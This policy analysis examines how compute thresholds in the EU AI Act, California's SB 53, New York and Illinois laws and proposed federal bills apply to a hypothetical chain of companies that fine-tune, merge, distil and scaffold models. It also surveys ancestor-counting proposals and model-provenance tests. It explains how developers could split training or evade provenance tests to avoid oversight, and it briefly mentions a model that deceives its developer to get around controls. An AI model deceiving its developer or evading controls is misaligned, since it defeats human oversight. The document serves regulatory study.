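The American thresholds are ten times the European one, and the state laws have no equivalent of the EU's one-third criterion for companies that modify somebody else's model. California's law counts later training towards a model's total, but it bases each developer's duties on the compute that developer has used. Those duties therefore probably don't apply to any of the six companies in the tenfold version of the worked chain.

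### From the executive order to the vetoed bill

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. No model on the market had crossed it by then, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in later American bills to this order. The order left open whether fine-tuning counted.

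California's 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. However, the clause applied only to "fine-tuning a covered model", meaning one the bill already regulated. Company A's model, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, was too small to be covered, so Company B could have used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune it without triggering the clause. In the chain as it stands, B, C and D each use less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so they would also have been below the compute threshold for fine-tuning.

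Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. CSIS notes that the vetoed bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, while SB 53 and New York's law apply only to model developers. This difference matters for a chain because a cloud company that rents chips to several members might see more of the chain than any one member does.

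### What SB 53 counts

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. This closes the gap in how Biden's order counted computing power, at least for a developer that keeps training its own model.

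The duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute for that model to meet the same specification. A frontier developer of any size must publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model, must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

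The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

SB 53's definitions don't mention distillation. The compute used to train a student model on a teacher model's answers counts like any other fine-tuning, but the compute used to train the teacher doesn't. The definitions also don't mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the compute used to generate the answers counts.

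### The worked chain in California

There are at least three ways to add up the chain's compute under these definitions. The first counts only the compute that each company used itself. The second counts A's original run plus the compute that the latest company, as "the developer", applied to the model. The third counts the compute of the whole lineage. The table gives the results for the tenfold version in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the 10^26 line is at 100. It leaves out company F, which trains nothing.

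| Company | Own compute only | A's run plus own compute | Whole lineage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 18 | 78 | 93 |
| D | 12 | 72 | 105 |
| E | 5 | 65 | 110 |

Only the whole-lineage count takes any model over the 10^26 line, making D's merged model a frontier model. The text gives this count some support because the compute total "shall include" the listed items, which leaves room for others, such as the training B and C did before D's merge.

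That still wouldn't make D a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must have used the compute itself. D used 12 units and downloaded the results of the rest. D's position is open to challenge, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the specification for a frontier model, which includes the original training run. One could argue that a company therefore "uses" all the compute in a model it builds on. But that stretches the ordinary meaning of "use". The reference to the original run also makes sense without that reading, since it requires a developer that has modified its own model to count the first run.

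The legislature's findings also support the narrower reading. They describe a law meant to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They add that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may be needed then, so lawmakers apparently knew they were leaving these companies out.

On the narrower reading, a model can be over the threshold in California while nobody has the duties, as in the EU. The gap is wider in California. In the EU, C or D could still become a provider by changing a model significantly, and a company that adds more than a third of the original compute normally becomes one. In California, a company can add almost 10^26 FLOP to somebody else's model without becoming a frontier developer. Three companies that each used 9 × 10^25 FLOP could produce a model trained with 2.7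 × 10^26 FLOP, and none of them would have the duties.

If one company took every step instead, its own compute would reach 105 units at the merge. The words "intends to use" might make it a frontier developer much earlier, because a company that planned all the steps would already intend to pass 10^26 when it started the first run. A company that decided on each step as it went would become a frontier developer later, perhaps only when it fine-tuned the second copy for the merge.

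A corporate group is harder to classify. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates, so six subsidiaries of one parent could argue that each is a separate person with its own compute total. A court might well reject this argument, especially if the parent had planned the chain and so "initiated the training" itself, but the drafting leaves more room for it than necessary.

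Company E benefits most from the lack of a distillation clause. Training its teacher model took 200 units of compute, twice the threshold, so the teacher's developer is a frontier developer. E itself used 5 units, a twentieth of the threshold, and the teacher's 200 units don't count toward E's model under any reading of the definitions.

F's scaffold adds no training compute. It could still matter to the model's developer, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute". But if the model has no frontier developer, there is nobody to assess that risk.

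Most real chains are too small to raise these questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and Composer 2.5 about 3.9 × 10^25, both under 10^26 however the compute is counted. The larger model that Cursor is training with SpaceXAI would be well over 10^26 by the earlier estimate.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally applied to distilled models too. Under the original act, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations counted only if the compute had cost over $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Illinois's law, SB 315, matches California's.

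Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore count in all three states, and the same question arises about who used the compute when another company did the original run. New York and Illinois also follow California in reserving the strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Each company's result in the table above is the same in New York and Illinois.

The deleted clause was the only part of any of these laws aimed at a step like E's. The teacher in the tenfold chain used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost about $140 million at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, so it would have met both of the original conditions for a frontier model. But the clause covered a distilled model only if the compute for producing it had cost more than $5 million. E's step would have cost about $3.5 million at the same prices, so the clause would not have covered E. A distillation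 step of a little over 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the ordinary threshold, would have cost enough to meet the requirement. Dropping the clause made New York's law consistent with California's, so developers that operate in both states now face one definition, but it also removed the only rule based on where a model's abilities came from.

### Claude models below the line

The discussion so far has assumed that a developer needs many steps to keep a frontier model under 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than that. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally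 overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. This rules out the easiest explanation, that Anthropic counted only the first training run. A commenter points out that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

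Anthropic had earlier given the impression that it would soon pass 10^26 FLOP. In a note reproduced by Willison, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said Anthropic had told him in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $30 million buys about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model could use twice that much compute and still be below the American line.

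McCandlish's statement gives no figures for individual models, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it. It also supports a threshold that Anthropic was already proposing, and it makes the company look efficient. But the statement seems unlikely to be made up, because AI companies usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

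A company with enough money and good methods can train a frontier model in the ordinary way, in one organization, and stay under the state laws' 10^26 threshold. It doesn't need six companies, a merge or a teacher. Splitting the work is still useful to developers who can't afford the whole run, but it may not be needed to avoid American thresholds.

Such a model can fall outside SB 53's requirements even if the law covers its developer. Suppose a company with over $500 million in revenue has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP and five below it. The one model makes the company a large frontier developer, but the company's framework and release reports have to cover only that model. If one of the other five is involved in a critical safety incident, the company is "encouraged, but not required" to report the incident.

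McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 line had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. The rules might not cover such cases even if the line moved, because most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. An intrusion into another company's systems that injured nobody could fall outside the definition however much compute was involved.

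The statement also weakens plans for international agreements, as backslashN notes. Some of these plans would let researchers publish algorithmic advances because the planners assume governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners expected, more clusters are large enough, including some that nobody monitors.

### Anthropic's proposal to lower the line

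Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. In its Advanced AI Framework of June, Anthropic (2026) recommended rules for companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

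In October somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, A, B, C and D in the tenfold chain each exceed the line with their own compute, which ranges from 1.2 × 10^25 for D to 6 × 10^25 for A, so it no longer matters who the total is attributed to. All four would have duties if they met the revenue or spending condition, and only E and F would still be under the line. Cursor's own training for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 would probably exceed it too.

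Lowering the threshold helps catch large steps and efficient single runs like Anthropic's, but a rule still has to specify whose compute counts. In the European version of the chain, no company passes 10^25 on its own, although the finished model does. DeepSeek's whole series up to V3.2 would also be below that threshold.

The best-known critic of the proposal is David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which he accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his further argument, from 30 November, that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP,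 a hundred times the proposed line, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller companies, which would help the largest laboratories.

The figure of 10^27 is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's. They could both be right if other companies' models, or Anthropic's own largest ones, use far more compute than the typical Claude model. Some frontier models would then need less than a tenth as much compute as others, and 10^25 would be at most a factor of ten below the efficient ones, which is still a wide margin but much smaller than a factor of a hundred.

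The concern about small companies applies less to the framework than to a compute threshold alone. Many startups could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, but few of them earn $500 million or spend $1 billion on research. The objection is stronger over the longer term, which Sacks's word "eventually" points to. Companies grow, and a fixed line at 10^25 becomes easier to cross every year, so a law could in time cover many firms whose models are nowhere near the frontier, and duties would then depend on revenue alone.

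By contrast, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the draft's terms are too weak for the current danger. His criticism is more about the duties in the bill than the 10^25 line.

### Updating the definition or replacing it

California lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. That power would have made the line easier to move. Instead, the state's technology department reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its threshold itself.

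The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider. Developers should be able to find out as early as possible, ideally before training, whether the law will apply to them. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. The department must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

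These criteria conflict. Counting a whole lineage's compute would close the gap in the worked chain, but it would make D's duties depend on records held by A, B and C. Counting only a developer's own compute is simpler, but it is why the chain escapes. Outsiders can't currently verify either figure because the reports SB 53 requires don't have to include training compute, which is why McCandlish's statement was news.

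Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* recommends that the state keep the law limited to the frontier and update the definition as more companies' models improve. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, similarly treats SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. All three positions are easier to defend if the law covers the most capable models, but reports on models above 10^26 FLOP produce little evidence about an equally capable model trained with 8 × 10^25.

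The Center for Data Innovation wants to replace the fixed figure because it considers the line both too broad and too narrow. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will be behind the frontier by then. Developers can also get a capable model with little compute by distilling a larger one or shrinking it in other ways. The Center wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

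Such a definition would apply to the finished model whoever built it, so it could cover E's distilled model and perhaps F's finished system. But it would do badly on California's criterion of early notice, because nobody can test a model before training it. A company in F's position might discover that it had duties only through its own tests, so a company that tested less would be less likely to find out.

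Congress has drafts of both types. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, uses the same 10^26 threshold as California. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the draft would add a revenue condition of $50 million even for an ordinary frontier developer, with a second tier at $500 million. It would therefore cover fewer companies than SB 53. If it became law, California's technology department would also have a reason to keep the 10^26 threshold.

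Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do and sets no fixed compute threshold. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* notes that the definition extends to systems that combine several models, which is unusual and could matter for scaffolds. The bill would give the federal government access to these models for testing, but wouldn't let it block a release or force a company to fix problems found in testing.

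None of these had become law by late November 2026, when *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on two more House proposals, a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford thought the states were more likely to act quickly. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) had just announced recommendations for mandatory state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on them with the legislature in January, when lawmakers should also receive the first review of the 10^26 line.

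## Proposals to count ancestors and teacher models

D's merged model exceeds the European and American thresholds only if the training done by four companies is added together. E's model also learned from a teacher model whose training doesn't count under any current law. Three proposals would change which compute counts. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute that goes into a project, except compute spent on resources that anyone can get for free. AI safety researcher David A. Dalrymple (davidad) would count every computation since September 2021 that may have shaped a model. He proposed this in *Compute Thresholds*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum by July 2023.

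The table applies each proposal to the European version of the worked chain. Its figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10. It assumes that B's, C's and D's models are open, like A's. It leaves out A's failed experiments, which Casper and colleagues would count, and any AI-written text in A's data, which Dalrymple would trace to its source.

| Company | Pistillo and Villalobos | Casper and colleagues | Dalrymple |
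|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| C | 9.3 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| D | 10.5 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| E | 11.0 | 0.5 or 200.5 | 211.0 |

### Fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos didn't want Biden's executive order to count all fine-tuning, because most of it is small and too common to track. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos instead looked for the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model, using data from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 DeepMind study of how loss depends on model size and training data.

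1. The standard deviation of the loss in that data is about 1%. To be 95% certain that an improvement is real, the loss has to fall by about two standard deviations, or 2%.
2. Loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute.
3. For the loss to fall to 0.98 of its old value, compute must therefore grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. Its similarity to the exponent of 0.15 is a coincidence.

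A test based on detection also needs a clause covering accumulated changes, because changes too small to detect can add up. By the same formula, 10% more compute lowers the loss by 1.4%, which a single comparison could easily miss. Ten such steps multiply compute by 2.6 and lower the loss by 13%. If a regulator tested each step alone, none would count. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore apply the 15% to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate".

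That clause would affect the worked chain if D's fine-tuning were slightly smaller. B, C and D each add more than 15% to the model they start from, but D adds only 16%. If D had used 1.1 units instead of 1.2, its share would have been 14.7%. Tested alone, D's fine-tuning would not count, and the merged model's total would be 9.3, below the threshold. If all the fine-tuning since A's release were added together, the total would be 10.4. More important for the chain, the proposal doesn't specify whether the aggregate includes fine-tuning by different companies, and its examples all involve a single developer.

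The derivation also has a flaw. In the Chinchilla formula, loss has a floor of about 1.69 that no amount of training removes, and the exponent of 0.15 describes only the part above the floor. For the Chinchilla model itself, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is above the floor. A 2% fall in the whole loss is about 0.04, or 16% of that 0.25, so compute would have to grow by a factor of

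0.84^(−1/0.15) ≈ 3.2.

By this calculation, the smallest detectable increase is around 200%, not 15%. A 15% cutoff may still be a sensible way to exclude small jobs, but the loss data provide no reason to prefer it to another cutoff.

Loss is also not the same as ability. Training R1-Zero took less than 4% of the compute used to pre-train its base model, so that training would not have counted on its own. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that there are exceptions and cite UL2R, a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks using between 0.1% and 1% of its pre-training compute.

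Their numerical example is wrong. They write that, with a 15% fine-tuning threshold, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. But 15% more compute brings such a model to only 1.7 × 10^25. It would need 8.5 × 10^25 of fine-tuning, almost six times its original training compute, to reach 10^26. For 15% to be enough, the original model would have to have used about 8.7 × 10^25. They may have been thinking of 15% of 10^26, which is 1.5 × 10^25.

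They argue that the rule is practical partly because fewer than ten developers had models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the mistake affects this argument. They also argue that only large organizations could afford to pass the 15% mark, since 15% of a 10^26 FLOP run costs over $15 million. This is true for very large base models, but for A's European model, 15% is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $630,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, which many startups could pay.

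### Lower lines for distilled and expanded models

For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos propose two solutions. The first would cover a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. The second would lower the student's threshold by the amount of compute that reuse saves. They estimate this saving at up to about tenfold, which would put the student's threshold as low as 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

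A tenfold reduction is near the top of what their evidence supports. A reinforcement-learning system that learned from earlier systems needed about a tenth of the steps to match one trained from scratch. Microsoft's Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But in the one comparison of language models that they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones for the same performance, which is only a 2.5-fold reduction.

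Either solution would cover E's model. Its teacher was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its own lineage total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is eleven times the lowered European threshold. The teacher rule would also cover what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold and never releases, selling only the student. They admit that covering such teachers depends on regulators checking for models that companies keep to themselves.

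The lowered threshold would cover many models besides E. Alibaba spent about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled R1 into, so the distilled model would be well over 10^24 FLOP. R1 would also be over the threshold, because it learned partly from R1-Zero's answers, and so would V3, which learned from an early version of R1. When most developers use some distillation, the threshold for distilled models becomes the one that usually applies.

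For model expansion, they suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious, with European thresholds a tenth as high. The cautious figure comes from an image model whose expansion saved 76% of training compute, since 24% of 10^26 is 2.4 × 10^25. A developer who enlarged a language model with a method that saved 22% would still face a threshold 80% lower. A's model, at 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed either European threshold before anyone had trained the enlarged version.

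F's scaffold adds no training, but Pistillo and Villalobos would count unusually heavy use of compute per answer as training. If the scaffold used 1,000 times the normal compute per answer, they would treat this as about 100 times more training compute, raising F's total from 11 to 1,100 units. No existing compute threshold makes this adjustment, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for deployed AI systems.

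### Everything a project spends

Casper and colleagues would count the developer's whole project rather than only the finished model. They include teacher models and branches that the developer tried and discarded, because developers could hide spending in any activity that a rule leaves out. Their example is DeepSeek-V3's reported cost. They exempt resources that are free and open to everyone, unless the same developer released them recently.

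Under this exemption, B, C and D in the worked chain all stay below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A's model is free to download, so B counts only its own 1.5 units. C and D likewise count only their own training, and the merge that takes the lineage over 10^25 FLOP adds nothing to D's count of 1.2 units. A is closest to the threshold, and its failed experiments count. If they used more than 4.0 units, A would exceed the threshold and be the first company in the chain with duties, even though its model is the weakest.

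E is harder to place because its teacher is a closed, paid service rather than a free resource. E's total is 200.5 units if it has to count the teacher's training, or 0.5 if it counts only what it used itself. E could avoid the question by distilling from an open model.

There is a good practical case for the exemption. A startup that downloads a model didn't pay for its training, often can't find out how much compute it took, and adds nothing to what anyone else could do by downloading the same file. Without the exemption, a student project built on a large open model could have a frontier developer's duties. The condition about recent releases is meant for a developer that publishes its own base model and then restarts the compute count at zero for the next stage. It would cover the chain if one company had taken all the steps in quick succession. DeepSeek is a less clear case because V3.2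 came out a year after V3. Its total could be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP or less than 10^24, depending on how many months count as recent.

The rule works well for large steps. Cursor's own training for Composer 2 was probably over the European threshold, so the model would count whether or not Kimi's training was included. But the argument that an open model adds nothing new applies to each link in a chain separately. Nobody may have been able to download a model like D's merged one before, even though every part of it was freely available.

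### The whole causal history

Dalrymple wanted to prevent accidents during training, so his rules would apply before and during a run. Above a "Frontier" threshold, government or international inspectors would watch the run and could pause it. Above a higher "Horizon" threshold, the run would need special permission. He gives no figures for either threshold. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, and a board of experts could lower them quickly if training became more efficient.

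These thresholds apply to the size of the compute graph, which contains all the computations in a run's causal history, back to before September 2021. This includes the base model, any models that "may have been used to generate some of the training data", and all of these models' ancestors. Each computation appears only once, so a shared ancestor isn't counted twice. D's total is 10.5 units, not 18.0, and E's is 211.0 because it includes the teacher's 200. D's merge therefore puts the chain over the line, and E's step brings the total to 21 times the line. The totals would be the same however many companies split the work.

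The word "may" in Dalrymple's rule is a problem because the web now contains a great deal of text written by AI, and a developer who trains on it can't show that none came from a particular model. DeepSeek found answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages it used for V3. Under the rule, the training of those models would count as part of V3's, and if any one of them used more than 10^25 FLOP, V3 would exceed the European threshold.

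In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP. If a recent copy of the web contains text from all of them, and they share no training, any model trained on that copy inherits at least 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is thirty times the European threshold, and a small model that a student trains overnight would inherit as much as a frontier model. The total would then depend mostly on when the developer collected the text. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, without counting inherited compute. If it were counted, almost every language model trained on recent web text would be above 10^25 FLOP, and raising the threshold slightly each day would not be enough to keep up.

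Dalrymple's proposal exempts a developer from tracing inputs if every input to the run is either random numbers or data that provably existed before September 2021. This is workable for an experiment, but a commercial model trained that way would have no information about the last five years.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a variant in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* (2025). He also counts base models and teachers, but stops tracing wherever a person has significantly changed the material. Training on an AI-written draft that a journalist rewrote would therefore not add the draft's source model to the count, but training on raw chatbot answers from a forum would add the chatbot's model. He also leaves out models that people tried and rejected. The cut-off narrows the count, but somebody has to decide which changes are significant across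 billions of pages. E could also hire people to edit the teacher's answers and argue that the 200 units no longer count.

### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower count

The developers that would have to do the counting prefer a much smaller total. The *Issue Brief* (2024) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, recommends leaving out discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It also leaves out calculations repeated to save memory, since they don't improve the model. It accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and it doesn't mention teacher models.

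Even small technical choices can change which step in a chain like this one crosses the line. The Frontier Model Forum counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, while Dalrymple suggests counting a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2 operations. If every company in the chain trained in 16-bit, his total for C could be as high as 11.2, and the chain would cross the line one step earlier.

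The Forum treats several separately trained models as one if a developer combines them and then trains the result further. D merges models without further training, so it is unclear whether D's model already has a single total of 10.5 or gets one only after E trains it. The brief also asks for a report on only the best variant of each base model in a period such as six months, because testing every variant would cost a lot and add little information. The developer judges which variant is best, for instance by benchmark scores, so one that was slightly worse overall but much better at hacking could go unreported.

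Erben and colleagues build on the Forum's method and give fuller reasons for its exclusions. They compare discarded experiments to earlier research, which also helps a developer without being part of the model. They object to counting a teacher's training because nobody can measure how much of it reaches the student. The same teacher can serve many students, and its answers resemble human-written data, which no rule counts. A developer who buys a dataset may not be able to tell that a model wrote it.

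They would also let a developer skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, since an error of about that size remains even after they average their two ways of estimating compute. This is harmless for a single developer far above the threshold. In the chain, however, D's own 1.2 units are 11% of its total of 10.5. If D may leave them out, its total falls to 9.3, below the threshold, and E could leave out its own step too. Like the 15% rule, an allowance for small amounts needs an aggregate clause that covers all the companies. Erben and colleagues partly provide for this by letting the regulator demand a full count, but the regulator would need a reason to demand one.

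The narrow method made more sense when pre-training used nearly all of the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training's share was 90–99% when the EU drafted the AI Act, but distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training have since made pre-training compute a less reliable guide.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Any rule that counts a model's ancestors requires knowing which models they are, and many models come without a record of this. An investigator who has the parameters of both a model and its suspected ancestor can compare them. If a company offers the model only as a service, the investigator has to rely on the model's answers.

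Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether one model descended from another by giving both short random prompts and calculating how often their next tokens agreed. Since unrelated models also agree fairly often, they also measured the suspect model's agreement with a set of control models. They concluded that the suspect descended from the possible parent only if it agreed with that model significantly more than with every control. On over 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80–90% of the true matches.

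These models had at most four billion parameters. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy further training on varied data can erase the resemblance, and that two models trained on similar data can look related when they aren't. B, C and D all do a lot of further training, so their models would be harder to trace than a typical fine-tuned model.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses shared mistakes to test whether one model derives from another, much as scholars work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied from. The method collects multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong consistently and confidently, and on which an unrelated model seldom picks the same wrong answer. It then tests the suspected derivative on those questions. In one demonstration, the ordinary chat version of a Qwen model gave the same answer as its base model on 39 of 40 such questions,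 while an unrelated model did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

Across 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones, this method found 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated ones. It found 93.5% of the related pairs in a test where the models ran with different prompts and settings. The investigator needs the source model's internal scores for each possible answer, so checking E's model against its closed teacher would require help from the teacher's developer.

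A false positive rate of 1% is low enough for checking whether a suspect model descends from a particular model, but too high for searching a large collection for unknown descendants. Suppose a regulator tested the 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face study by Laufer and colleagues for descent from A's model, and 1,000 of them were descendants. The test would find 878 of these and wrongly flag about 18,600 others, so fewer than one in twenty flagged models would be genuine descendants. False matches also become likely when a regulator compares one suspect model with many possible parents. If there are 50 candidates and none is the real parent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, assuming that the errors are independent.

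Other methods control this error directly. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a list of likely relatives that should include all the true ones with a chosen probability. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 names. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests for traces of the random order of the original model's training data. The test gives an exact p-value, the probability of finding traces at least as strong if the two models were unrelated, but it works only if the original developer kept a record of the order.

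Both *Stemma* and the test by Nikolić and colleagues assume that the company under suspicion isn't trying to defeat them. A company with a reason to hide its model's origin might train the model to stop giving the telltale answers, or detect the test questions. A positive result also doesn't show how much compute went into either model, so a regulator could learn that D's model is related to C's and still be unable to calculate 10.5.

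Regulators depend on developers to report how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it reviewed had an independent way to check these figures, or to tell whether a company had used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is a reasonable way to choose which developers to question, but it can't distinguish an efficient developer from one that didn't report a teacher model.

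### The burden on small developers

The 15% rule needs its aggregate clause to work, but the clause weakens the rule's main benefit for small developers. A hobbyist who adds 1% to a model could ignore a rule that tested each step alone. Under the aggregate clause, the hobbyist has to know how much earlier modifiers added, because if they added 14.5%, another 1% takes the total past 15%. A developer who merges models needs the whole list of ancestors, not just a running total. Keeping such a list would take little work if every developer published one with each model, but if one company in the chain leaves it out, no later developer can produce a correct total.

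Pistillo and Villalobos argued that their lower thresholds for distilled models would affect few developers, since fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. They added that the number could rise quickly because distillation is cheap, and that a team of six made Orca. Dalrymple left registration and verification for later work. His rule would be hardest for small teams to follow, since a frontier laboratory can at least keep records of its own data from the start.

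Casper and colleagues' exemption largely avoids this problem. To work out its total, a company that builds on free models needs only its own bills and logs, which B, C and D all have.

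## Retesting a model after accumulated change

Counting a model's ancestors and teachers requires records that many developers don't have. A rule can instead require a new safety test once a model has improved enough since its last full test, whatever produced the improvement. Many small steps can then together trigger a test even if none would alone, as long as the developer keeps measuring from the last full test.

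### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect in October of that year, set up two levels of testing. In a quick preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. If it was, Anthropic ran a new comprehensive assessment for dangerous abilities, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. Either of two conditions made a model notably more capable:

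1. On automated tests in risky fields, it had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold or greater rise in effective compute.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of the model had accumulated.

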